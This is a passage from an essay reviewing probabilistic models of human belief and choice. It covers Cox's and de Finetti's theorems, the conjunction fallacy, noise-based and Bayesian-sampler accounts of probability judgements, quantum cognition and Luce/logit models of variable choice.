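A model that predicts the commuter's judgement of 0.63 may describe the problem her mind solves or how her mind solves it. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr called these the computational and algorithmic levels of explanation. We can know that a cash register adds up prices without knowing how it carries digits. Similarly, the commuter's judgement could be close to 0.63 even if she doesn't multiply any probabilities. She might recall ten cloudy mornings and count the rainy ones. Her judgement would then be 0.63 on average, but it might be 0.5 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday.

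Most Bayesian models in psychology describe the mind at the computational level, and a model can be true of one part of the mind without being true of the rest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Bayesianism* notes that the system under study may be a whole agent, a subsystem such as perception, or a computer. Good evidence that vision follows Bayes's rule therefore doesn't show that a person's opinions about trains or elections follow it.

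### What Cox and de Finetti proved

Some researchers think mathematics already favours probabilistic models, because any rational way of handling uncertainty has to follow probability theory. They usually cite Savage's theorem and two others.

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox considered a reasoner who gives each proposition a number for its plausibility given her evidence. He required the number for "not A" to depend only on the number for A, and the number for "A and B" to depend only on the numbers for B and for A given B. If she could work out a conclusion in two ways, both had to give the same number. With some technical assumptions, any such numbers can be rescaled into probabilities, so that the numbers for A and "not A" add up to 1 and the number for "A and B" is the number for B times the number for A given B. The technical assumptions matter because the result can fail when there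 are only finitely many propositions, as Joseph Halpern showed in 1999.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets instead. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, and that a credence of 0.6 makes her willing to pay up to £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it wins. If she buys one ticket on rain and one on no rain for £6 each, she spends £12 and gets back £10 whatever happens. Bettors call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that someone's betting prices leave her open to a sure loss if and only if those prices break the rules of probability.

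Both theorems are about consistency, but neither implies that people are consistent, or that a woman who gave these two credences would buy both tickets.

### Why the theorems say little about the mind

Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, accepts the theorems' premises for the sake of argument but objects that the conclusion is too weak to be useful. The theorems prove that some probability function fits a rational reasoner's judgements, but not that it is simple. Three propositions can be true or false in eight combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so a modeller has seven numbers to choose. With k propositions there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 numbers, which is more than a million for 20 propositions. Practical models avoid this by assuming that most propositions are independent of one another, but the theorems give no reason to expect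 that a person's judgements will fit that assumption.

The rules of probability also allow almost any response to evidence. With six pieces of evidence, there are 64 combinations that a person might have learned, from none of the pieces to all six. Davis points out that the person's credences in a conclusion, one for each combination, could be any 64 values between 0 and 1 without breaking a rule.

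His main example compares two inferences. In the first, someone who knows nothing about the Catholic Church sees photographs of priests, all of them men, and estimates the probability that all 400,000 priests are male. A reasonable prior assigns 0.1 to all being male, 0.1 to all being female, and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. Her probability that all are male then rises to 0.2 after one photograph, 0.33 after three and 0.6 after eleven.

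The second experiment is the same, except that the photographs show baby boys and the claim is that every baby born in Brazil last year was male. The sensible prior here treats each birth as an independent coin toss. After eleven photographs of boys, every other baby still has an even chance of being a girl, so the claim remains absurd. Someone who used this prior for priests could never generalise from a sample. Using the priest prior for babies would soon lead someone to suspect that all the babies were boys. Davis considers either mistake far more irrational than the usual violations of probability theory in experiments. Choosing the right prior depends entirely on knowledge about priests and babies, so a person could make either mistake and still satisfy Cox's conditions.

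Probability theory can even accommodate erratic answers. Suppose someone's credence that all priests are male is 0.1 before any photographs, 0.9 after one and after two, and 0.1 again after three. She is coherent if she thought the experimenter would almost certainly show no photographs if some priests were women and exactly two if all were men. This explanation has as many adjustable numbers as there are answers to explain.

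Davis is right that these proofs can't show whether a probabilistic model describes the mind. They do establish which sets of judgements are incoherent, so experiments can test people for coherence. To test whether people make good use of what they know, an experiment also needs an independent way to determine the right prior.

### Evidence that people predict well

Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum based their priors on real-world data in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked people to predict quantities such as a film's total earnings, given its earnings so far, or a man's lifespan, given his current age. Other questions concerned the lengths of poems, the baking times of cakes, the reigns of pharaohs and the terms of US congressmen. Each participant saw one of five starting values for each quantity. For most of the quantities, they used records to find how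 the real values were distributed.

They assumed that we are equally likely to come across a film or a life at any point in its course. If its total length is T, the probability of coming across it at a particular earlier point t is proportional to 1/T. Multiplying this by the prior gives a credence for every possible total, and the prediction is the median, which the total is equally likely to be above or below.

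The shape of the prior determines how the prediction depends on t. Life spans cluster around an average, so the prediction for a young man is close to that average, while the prediction for a man of 96 is only a few years above his current age. Film earnings have no typical size, since a few films earn far more than the rest. If the prior is proportional to T^(−γ), the best prediction is t multiplied by 2^(1/γ). With γ = 1.5, a film that has made $10 million should make about $16 million, and one that has made $100 million about $159 million. For congressmen's terms, the prediction adds a roughly constant number of years to the time already served.

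For most quantities, people's median predictions were close to the ideal ones, and their pattern changed from one quantity to the next as the ideal pattern did. For pharaohs, people's predictions followed the right pattern but the reigns they guessed were too long, as they would be if people reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how long pharaohs ruled.

These results describe groups better than individuals. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed that the median of a crowd's predictions could match the ideal prediction even if each person knew only two or three examples of films or life spans and used a simple rule. Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish responded in 2009 by having each person make a long series of predictions, and concluded that individuals do know a good deal about these distributions. Either way, people's expectations reflect the statistics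 of their environment, which Cox's conditions do not require.

### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known evidence against probabilistic models comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In one version, 142 students saw only these two statements, and 85% chose the second.

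People make a similar error when they judge frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" four pages of a novel would contain, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. The average answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place.

Some critics think the Linda question misleads people, who may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments that avoid this problem by listing "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, or by having people bet on events without using the word "probability". The fallacy rate in these experiments drops to between 10% and 50%. It is between 20% and 40% when people are asked how many of a group of women like Linda are bank tellers, and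 how many are feminist bank tellers. Much of the 85% rate therefore seems to come from the wording, but some people still commit the fallacy when the wording is changed.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people also commit the conjunction fallacy when there is nothing to resemble. Costello and Watts note that people commit it when asked whether Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist, and when asked about aliens on imaginary planets.

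### Whether modellers choose priors to fit the answers

If a modeller can choose the prior after seeing the data, a good fit is weak evidence that people think according to probability theory. Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a similar criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They compared Bayes's rule to a vote count in which each hypothesis gets votes from the prior and from the data, and the largest total wins. All the psychological content is in the modeller's choice of hypotheses and priors, and they thought many studies did too little to justify these choices or connect them with mental processes.

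Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such explanations "just-so stories" in 2012, complaining of "too many arbitrary ways that priors, likelihoods etc. can be altered". One of their examples is perceived speed. Faint moving patterns often look slower than clear ones, which makes sense if the visual system has a prior that most things move slowly and relies on it more when the evidence is poor. But at high speeds faint patterns can look faster, and a modeller can accommodate this too by changing the assumed likelihoods.

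Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2013 that researchers publish results from tasks on which people look optimal and pay less attention to similar tasks on which people don't. They also pointed out that some studies assume people report the most probable hypothesis, while others assume people choose each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, and that a model's success can depend on which assumption researchers make.

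Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012 that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models, that frameworks are always flexible, and that experiments test the particular models built in them. They also denied that these models imply people are optimal in general, because a Bayesian answer is only as good as the prior and likelihoods behind it. In *Relevant and Robust* (2015), Noah Goodman and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis that graded choice rules have long been standard in psychology and that the criticised models still did well under reasonable alternative assumptions.

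The replies defend the framework, but a model's agreement with people's answers is still weaker evidence when its prior was fitted to those answers. The film and life-span predictions are good evidence because the priors came from records. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no such record for time spent waiting on the telephone and inferred a suitable prior from people's answers, so agreement there shows much less. An observer of a single person usually has the same problem, because the observer seldom has a record of that person's prior and has to infer it from her answers.

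### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts offer a way to reconcile coherent beliefs with incoherent answers. In their model, a person estimates the probability of A by recalling past episodes and counting those in which A happened. Her memory is accurate on the whole, but she misreads each episode with probability d. If A truly happened in a proportion P of the episodes, she correctly counts (1 − d)P of them and wrongly counts d(1 − P) of the rest. Her average estimate is therefore

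(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, this is 0.8P + 0.1. On average, she estimates 0.1 for an event with probability 0, 0.5 for one with probability 0.5, and 0.9 for a certain one. Although the misreadings are random, they push her estimates towards 0.5. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism and have observed it many times.

The same error can make her estimates for a set of competing outcomes add up to more than 1. Suppose one of three horses must win and each has a probability of 1/3. Her average estimate for each is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.367, so the three add up to 1.1. If she used these estimates to price three tickets, each paying £10 if its horse won, she would pay £11 in total and be certain to get back only £10. With only two horses, her estimates add up to exactly 1 on average, whatever the horses' chances, because one estimate is too high by as much as the other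 is too low. Earlier experiments had found both patterns.

Costello and Watts then looked for combinations of judgements in which the errors cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If the four true values are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, her average estimates are 0.5, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.66. Three of these estimates are biased, but 0.5 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 is still 0.

To test this, they used data from 83 people who had judged the chances of Irish weather, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Participants rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts 49% of the time. Yet the combination of four judgements averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, close to the predicted zero. It is hard to see why rules of thumb that ignore probability theory would produce errors that cancel so closely.

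A second experiment, with 66 people, gave less clear results. The same combination averaged −3.90, and another that should also be zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts report that the two together average −0.01, but this hides small deviations from zero in opposite directions. The stronger evidence in this experiment comes from combinations in which the errors shouldn't cancel, such as P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A), which should average d instead of zero. Four such combinations gave similar values, and two that should equal 2d gave about twice as much. People with a higher estimated d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (correlation 0.57).

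In this model, conjunction fallacies occur when two true probabilities are close and a random error reverses their order. This can't happen more than half the time, so the model can't explain an 85% rate. A later version assumes more noise for conjunctions. If Linda's true chances are 0.05 of being a bank teller and 0.04 of being a feminist bank teller, and d is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the average estimates are 0.14 and 0.22, so the model predicts that most people would make the error. But when the true probability of the conjunction is above 0.5, extra noise lowers its average estimate. In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people commit the fallacy in that range too. They add that the model predicts estimates above zero even for impossible events, such as a flying cat made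 of cheese outside the window.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same bias without misreading. A person remembers or imagines a few cases and then allows for how few there are. Someone who pictures a single throw at a coconut, and sees it hit, shouldn't conclude that she will always hit. If she imagines N cases and the event happens in S of them, her estimate is

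(S + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β describes a prior over how probable events in general are. It has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. With β = 1, the single successful throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3 instead of 1.

With N = 8 and β = 1, her estimate is (S + 1)/10. On average S is 8P, so the average estimate is 0.8P + 0.1. This is the formula from the noise model with d = 0.1, and in general the two formulas agree when d = β/(N + 2β). All the results about horses and weather events therefore follow from both models. The Bayesian sampler needs the extra assumption that people imagine fewer cases when they have to check two things at once to produce high rates of the conjunction fallacy.

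Both models predict the same average answers from her, but the shift towards 0.5 is an error only in the noise model. In the Bayesian sampler, the shift makes her estimates more accurate, given how few cases she considered, although it also makes them incoherent.

### Telling the two models apart

Zhu and colleagues compared the models on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day. Suppose that out of 1,000 days, 100 are frosty, 100 are icy and 80 are both, so the true answer is 0.8. In the noise model with d = 0.1, a person correctly recalls 90 of the frosty days as frosty, but also misremembers 90 of the other 900 as frosty. The person recalls about 77 of these 180 days as icy, which gives 0.43. In the Bayesian sampler, the formula for conditional probabilities is the same as for any others, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.

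The models also differ in how much answers vary. If someone considers eight cases of an event that never happens, these are the predictions:

| Judgement | Probability theory plus noise | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the impossible event | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of that estimate | 0.11 | 0 |
| Average estimate of ice, given frost | 0.43 | 0.74 |

The sampler's answer to the impossible event doesn't vary because S is 0 every time, so she always says (0 + 1)/10.

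Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about closely related kinds of weather, such as "icy" and "frosty". The noise model predicts that eight combinations of conditional judgements should be zero, but seven weren't. The Bayesian sampler best fit the average answers of 40 participants, and the noise model best fit those of 18. In another experiment, with 84 people and less closely related kinds of weather, the Bayesian sampler fit best for 52. But fits to the individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers allowed people to consider in the models. The conditional judgements also can't show that people adjust for small samples, because a noise model that treated conditional questions like any others would predict the same averages.

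In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues therefore looked at variability. Estimates vary most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1, as expected if people count cases in a small sample. The review *Noise in Cognition* reports the same pattern when people repeatedly estimate the share of geometric shapes on a screen. If m is someone's average estimate, the noise model predicts a variance of m(1 − m)/N. The Bayesian sampler subtracts d(1 − d)/N from this, so variability disappears before the average reaches 0 or 1. Sundh and colleagues found such a reduction in the pooled data of all four experiments they analysed, with samples of about three to seven cases. The reduction was statistically significant for only a minority of individuals, as they expected, because each person answered each question only three times.

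Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, drew a different conclusion from Zhu and colleagues' data. His analysis required each person's underlying probabilities to be coherent and allowed for rounding. The best model included noise in reading the sampled cases, but treated conditional questions as the Bayesian sampler does. The Bayesian sampler did worse partly because it rules out extreme answers, which people often give. In the two experiments, 41% and 60% of answers were outside the range that the best estimates of d allowed.

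I don't think these analyses settle which mechanism is right. Most participants round to the nearest 5%, and someone who answers 5% three times appears not to vary, even if her unrounded estimates differed. In Sundh and colleagues' test, this rounding could make the noise model look worse than it is. But the sampler's difficulty with extreme answers depends on how Powell models rounding and stray responses.

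A larger experiment raises a problem for both models. Huang and colleagues collected 78 judgements from each of 1,162 people, many of them about which candidate would win a US state. Both models imply that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to 1 on average, but people's answers added up to more than 1. Participants judged "Biden wins" and "Trump wins", not "Biden doesn't win", so they may not have thought of the two as exact opposites. In practice, though, no one else could have won.

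An asymmetric prior might explain this. Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people judged the chances of dice rolls, and found a bias towards low estimates that the Bayesian sampler can capture with such a prior. But a prior that favours low estimates makes the estimated probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than 1, whereas in the elections they added up to more than 1. The sampler could fit both results with a different prior for each task, but Bowers and Davis's complaint would then apply to it.

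None of these experiments tests how people revise a belief when they receive new evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses data on this using the logarithm of the odds, where Bayes's rule adds the prior to the strength of the evidence and gives each a weight of 1. One group of participants had weights statistically indistinguishable from 1, but their answers contained a lot of random error. Another group was conservative, changing its beliefs less than it should. Although the first group followed Bayes's rule on average, the conservative group made better decisions because its answers were less erratic.

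### Thinking with limited resources

Exact Bayesian inference is often impossible in practice, since the number of combinations doubles with each added proposition. Falk Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose in *Resource-Rational Analysis* that people make the best use of limited time and computing power. On their account, a departure from Bayes's rule is rational if the benefit of correcting it wouldn't justify the extra time and computing power.

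*One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul and colleagues, applies this idea to sampling. Suppose one of two options is right with probability 0.7. Someone who imagines a single case and goes with it will choose correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three cases and a majority vote, this rises to 61%, and with unlimited cases to 70%. The first case improves on guessing by 8 percentage points, and the next two add only 3. Someone who could spend the time on other decisions should therefore often stop after a few cases. This fits Sundh and colleagues' small samples, and it explains why people often choose an option about as often as it is right, even though they would do better to always choose the likelier one.

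Sampling also helps to explain why wording affects probability judgments. People give different probabilities that someone is a lawyer and that the person is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The examples may affect which cases come to mind first. The original Bayesian sampler does not model this, but *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, in which each imagined case resembles the one before, reproduces the effect. It also reproduces anchoring, where a number that someone has just considered pulls their next estimate towards it.

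Resource-rational models are open to a complaint like the one about priors, because a modeller who chooses the penalty for mental effort after seeing people's mistakes can make many of those mistakes look sensible. The models are more convincing when they predict how behaviour will change. For example, they predict that people will choose the likelier option more consistently when the rewards are higher, and experiments have confirmed this. In economics, rational inattention develops a related idea by including a penalty for acquiring information.

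### Quantum probability

Other researchers keep the idea that people follow a formal theory of probability but change the theory. In *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025) define quantum cognition as using the probability rules of quantum mechanics without the physics. They don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

*A quantum theoretical explanation for probability judgment errors* (Busemeyer, Franco and colleagues, 2011) applies these rules to Linda. The reader's state of mind after the description can be pictured as an arrow on a page, and each possible answer as a line through the arrow's tail. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line. If the line for "feminist" is 20° from the arrow and the line for "bank teller" is 80° from it in the same direction, the probabilities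 are 0.88 and 0.03.

To judge both together, the reader first considers "feminist", which has probability 0.88, and the arrow moves onto the "feminist" line. The "bank teller" line is now only 60° away, so "bank teller" has probability 0.25. The conjunction therefore has probability 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22, which is higher than the 0.03 for "bank teller" alone. Thinking of Linda as a feminist has made it easier to imagine her as a feminist who works in a bank.

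If she considered the statements in the other order, the result would be 0.03 × 0.25, or less than 0.01. The theory therefore predicts that the order of questions matters, and it does. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, compared with 57% when they had just been asked about Al Gore. In 2014, Zheng Wang and colleagues derived a more precise prediction, that the share of people who give the same answer to both questions (both yes or both no) shouldn't depend on the order. The prediction held closely across 70 national surveys. I think this is the best evidence for the quantum approach, because the prediction has no adjustable numbers.

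The evidence from probability estimates is less favourable to the quantum model. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, tested combinations of judgements that should agree with probability theory if the quantum model is right, and found the deviations that the noise model predicts. The original quantum model also can't explain why a few people judge a conjunction more probable than either of its parts. Huang and colleagues' newer model adds a random response process and lets each person be anywhere between fully Bayesian and strongly quantum. This makes it more realistic but also more flexible, so it needs tests on judgements not used to fit it.

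### Reading credences off behaviour

Suppose a commuter's estimates of the chance that her train is cancelled average 14% over many occasions. If the noise model is right and her d is 0.1, an observer can recover her underlying credence by solving 0.8P + 0.1 = 0.14, which gives P = 0.05. He can estimate d from how far her estimates for "cancelled and raining" and "cancelled and dry" together exceed her estimate for "cancelled". He could learn little from a single answer, because it could easily be 0 or 0.3.

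The Bayesian sampler also gives 0.05, but here that is the probability she would settle on after unlimited reflection. Her estimate of 0.14 is a sensible adjustment for having considered only a few cases. To predict whether she will check the timetable, the observer should use the estimate she acts on, which will vary from one morning to the next.

A resource-rational person's beliefs depend on the stakes. If she thinks harder when the prize is larger, she may bet on one event when the prize is a cup of tea and on another when it is a holiday, which Savage's axiom P4 rules out. An observer could measure the credence she uses for the larger prize more precisely, but that credence may not guide her everyday choices.

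An observer who accepts only the computational-level claim may learn more about a person's credences from her experience than from what she says. If 10 of the 200 trains she has tried to take were cancelled, he can start by assuming that her credence in a cancellation is 0.05. This method fails when her information is wrong, as with the pharaohs, and he may not know what she has heard from other people.

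On the quantum view, he must also record the order in which she considered things. When answering one question changes her answer to another, no single probability function covers both, so he can't combine her answers into the one set of credences that Savage's theorem requires.

If people judge probability by resemblance or other rules of thumb, there may be no underlying credence to recover. Davis similarly worries that people in experiments will supply a number between 0 and 1 when asked for one, even though it may have little to do with what they thought beforehand. The observer can still predict what a person will say or do when asked in a particular way, but averaging her answers to different wordings would give him a number that describes none of them. The errors that cancel in Costello and Watts's weather data are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, at least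 for familiar events. Coherence may also help the observer decide how far to rely on her estimates, since *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports that people whose judgements are more coherent also tend to be more accurate.

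## From utilities to choice probabilities

Savage's theorem describes a person with one fixed ranking of her options. But people often choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday from the same menu. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites many experiments in which people gave different answers when researchers repeated a question. Under the theorem, someone who does this is either indifferent between the options or has broken an axiom. To learn more from such choices, an observer needs a model of how often a person will choose each option, given what she wants.

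The variation has a pattern. In a 1951 study, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same bets many times. If someone accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee assumed that accepting and declining it were equally good for that person, and they used these bets to estimate the person's utilities. On the remaining bets, people sometimes chose the option with the lower estimated utility, but less often when the difference in utility was larger.

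### Odds that ignore the rest of the menu

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a commuter takes the train on half of her mornings, the bus on a third and her bicycle on a sixth. The odds of train over bus are 3 to 2. If someone steals the bicycle, the condition implies that the odds stay at 3 to 2, so she takes the train on 60% of mornings.

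If every option has some chance of being chosen, the condition leads to a formula. Write P(x, S) for the probability that she chooses x from the menu S. Take cycling as the standard, and give each option the weight w(x) = P(x, S)/P(cycling, S). By the condition, this ratio is the same in every menu that contains both options, so the train always has a weight of 3, the bus 2 and cycling 1. The probabilities in a menu are proportional to these weights and add up to 1, so

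P(x, S) = w(x) / (sum of the weights of all the options in S)

This also holds for menus without cycling, because adding cycling wouldn't change the odds between the other options. Conversely, anyone who follows the formula chooses x over y with odds of w(x) to w(y) in every menu that contains both. The result is therefore another representation theorem. It fixes the weights except for their unit, so 6, 4 and 2 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1.

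To connect the weights with utilities, modellers usually set w(x) = exp(u(x)/σ), where σ measures how noisy her choices are. With two options, this gives the logit formula:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))/σ))

Reward models trained on people's comparisons use this formula too. The derivation doesn't require utility to be the logarithm of the weight, and some economists call the weight itself the utility. Justifying the logarithm requires an account of why choices vary.

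### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's condition fails when some options are near-copies of each other. Suppose another commuter drives on half of her mornings and takes a red bus on the rest. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She would presumably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But under the Luce rule, the odds of car over red bus must stay even. Since she doesn't care about colour, the rule predicts that she will choose each of the three options a third of the time. The economist Gerard Debreu made the same objection in 1960, using a recording of Debussy and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony.

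This failure can also mislead an observer about what she wants. If he sees her choose the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, he will give the car twice the weight of the red bus. He will then predict that she would drive on two thirds of mornings if the blue bus stopped running, when she would drive on half. Modellers can avoid the mistake by treating her as choosing first between car and bus and then between buses, but they need to know which options she sees as alike.

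### Why choices vary

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the logit formula in the early 1970s without assuming that people choose at random. In his model, an option's utility has a part the analyst can predict and a part the analyst can't, which might depend on a commuter's heavy bag or passing mood. The commuter always takes the option with the highest total utility. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same assumption in models of sequential choice, where a person's decisions look random because the analyst sees only some of what the person sees.

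The formula follows if the unpredictable parts are independent and have a particular skewed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. To see why, suppose each option x has an alarm that goes off at a constant rate w(x), however long it has been silent. The chance that x's alarm rings first is its share of the total rate, which is the Luce rule. Taking the negative logarithm of each waiting time gives the earliest alarm the highest number, and the number for x equals ln w(x) plus a random term with a Gumbel distribution. Choosing by the Luce rule is therefore equivalent to maximising ln w(x) plus Gumbel noise, which gives a reason to treat the logarithm of the weight as a utility. The trouble with the buses arises because their unpredictable parts aren't independent, since a heavy bag makes both buses less attractive at once.

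The same formula can describe the errors of a person whose tastes stay fixed but who misjudges how good the options are. She is less likely to get their order wrong when the difference between them is large. The formula can also be derived by choosing the probabilities that maximise her average utility plus σ times their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Rawat and Rust describe a learning algorithm that uses such an entropy term to make a machine keep trying different actions. Describing people with this term means assuming that their choices are as random as they can be for a given average utility.

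These two readings have opposite implications for someone who chooses on her behalf. Suppose tea has a utility of 1, coffee has a utility of 0 and the noise is 1, so she picks tea 73% of the time under either reading. If the noise is error, choosing for herself gives her an average utility of 0.73, and a helper who always brought tea would raise it to 1. If the noise is a real change in taste, she picks coffee on the days when she wants it, and letting her choose gives her 0.31 more utility on average than always bringing her tea.

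The randomness may also come from a decision not to find out more. In rational inattention models, a person can learn exactly how good her options are today, but learning has a cost, usually proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty. Matějka and McKay (2011), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that if the options look equivalent beforehand, her best strategy produces the ordinary logit formula. The noise is then λ, the price of information. If the options don't look equivalent, Matějka and McKay obtain a generalised version:

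P(x) = q(x)·exp(u(x)/λ) / (sum of q(y)·exp(u(y)/λ) over all the options y)

Here q(x) is how often she chooses x on average over all the situations she thinks she might face, so it depends on her prior beliefs. Suppose the train is usually better than the bus, and q is 0.8 for the train and 0.2 for the bus. On a morning when the two are equally good, she still takes the train 80% of the time. An observer who used the ordinary formula would infer a utility gap of 1.39λ in the train's favour, mistaking the effect of her prior beliefs for a preference. The generalised model also correctly treats duplicate buses as a single option, so adding the blue bus doesn't make driving less likely.

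In this account, avoiding her mistakes would not be worth the effort. A helper who already knows about today's delays can improve on her choices, but one who would need the same effort to find out has no advantage over her.

### Credences as tendencies to sample

In 2016 the philosopher Thomas Icard proposed that a credence is a tendency in how a person randomly simulates what might happen. On his account, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tends to imagine rain in 60% of these simulations, and doesn't have to store the number 0.6. The Bayesian sampler discussed above instead models how people turn such samples into numerical estimates.

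The proposal gives credences a role in producing choices, which Savage's definition of belief in terms of bets does not. It also explains how credences could obey the rules of probability without any calculation. Each simulated morning is either wet or dry, so her tendencies to simulate a wet one and a dry one add up to 1. This explanation requires her to draw from the same mental model each time, which might not hold, because different questions may bring different cases to mind.

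If she imagines one morning and bets on what she sees, she bets on rain 60% of the time. This is the Luce rule with her credences as weights. If she keeps imagining mornings until one kind of weather is k cases ahead, and p is her credence in rain, the probability that she bets on rain is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and k = 2, this is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Someone with a credence of 0.69 who stopped after one case would choose the same way, so her bets alone don't show whether she is more confident or thinks for longer.

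Sampling can also hide how much she cares. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3, and each day she imagines one possible morning and takes an umbrella if that morning is rainy. She takes the umbrella 30% of the time whether getting wet would annoy her or make her seriously ill. An observer using the logit formula with the noise set at 1 would infer that leaving it at home has a utility 0.85 higher than taking it, even if she dreads getting wet. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to know how she decides as well as how often she chooses each option.

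### What choice rates can identify

Even when the logit formula is right, choice rates don't separate utility from noise. With a utility gap of 1 and noise of 1, the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. With a gap of 2 and noise of 2, the exponent is the same, so the rate is still 73%. If one person chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and another does so 88% of the time, the second may have a stronger preference for tea or may be more careful.

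Comparisons within one person are safer if the noise is the same throughout. If she picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and tea over milk 88% of the time, the utility gap between tea and milk is twice the gap between tea and coffee. Utility gaps can also be measured in money. If she chooses tea and coffee equally often when coffee is 50 cents cheaper, tea is worth 50 cents more to her, whatever the noise.

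Without an assumption about the noise, choice rates don't even show which option has the higher average utility. Suppose someone chooses tea on 60% of mornings and coffee on 40%. If she prefers tea by 1 unit on the tea mornings and coffee by 2 units on the coffee mornings, coffee has the higher average utility, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If she prefers coffee by only 1 unit on the coffee mornings, tea's average utility is higher by 0.2.

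Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In their example, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of 20 units. Her utility for an amount m is m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. She takes the gamble only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. Yet the gamble's expected utility, averaged over occasions, is about 0.05 higher than the utility of the certain unit, because the difference between the two tends to be larger when she prefers the gamble.

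This example assumes, by convention, that 1 unit of money has a utility of 1 in every mood. If 20 units had a utility of 1 in every mood instead, her choices would be the same, but the average would favour the certain payment by about 0.05. Averaging over moods therefore needs an assumption about how her utilities in different moods compare, much as Savage's theorem needs one about utility in the rain and in dry weather. The problem doesn't arise if her utilities are fixed and she only misjudges them.

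Assumptions about noise can also determine which theory of choice fits the data best. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which alternatives to expected utility fitted better when the researchers assumed the same noise for every choice, but not when they let it vary.

Economists have also asked whether choice rates reveal how often a person has each possible ranking of her options. With three options, the rates from every menu settle this, but with four they may not. Suppose she has one of these two rankings each morning, with equal probability:

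- tea, coffee, milk, juice
- coffee, tea, juice, milk

Another person is equally likely to have either of these:

- tea, coffee, juice, milk
- coffee, tea, milk, juice

Suppose two people each choose tea over coffee half the time and milk over juice half the time, and neither takes milk or juice when tea or coffee is available. Their choice rates are the same in every menu. But on mornings when they prefer tea to coffee, the first person prefers milk to juice and the second prefers juice to milk. Observing their choices among lotteries can help distinguish them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if a person maximises expected utility in every mood, her choice rates among lotteries determine how often she has each set of preferences.

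### What response times add

People usually take longer to choose between options that they like about equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern to learn about the noise. They assume that the larger the utility gap a person experiences on a given occasion, the faster she chooses, but they don't need to know how much faster.

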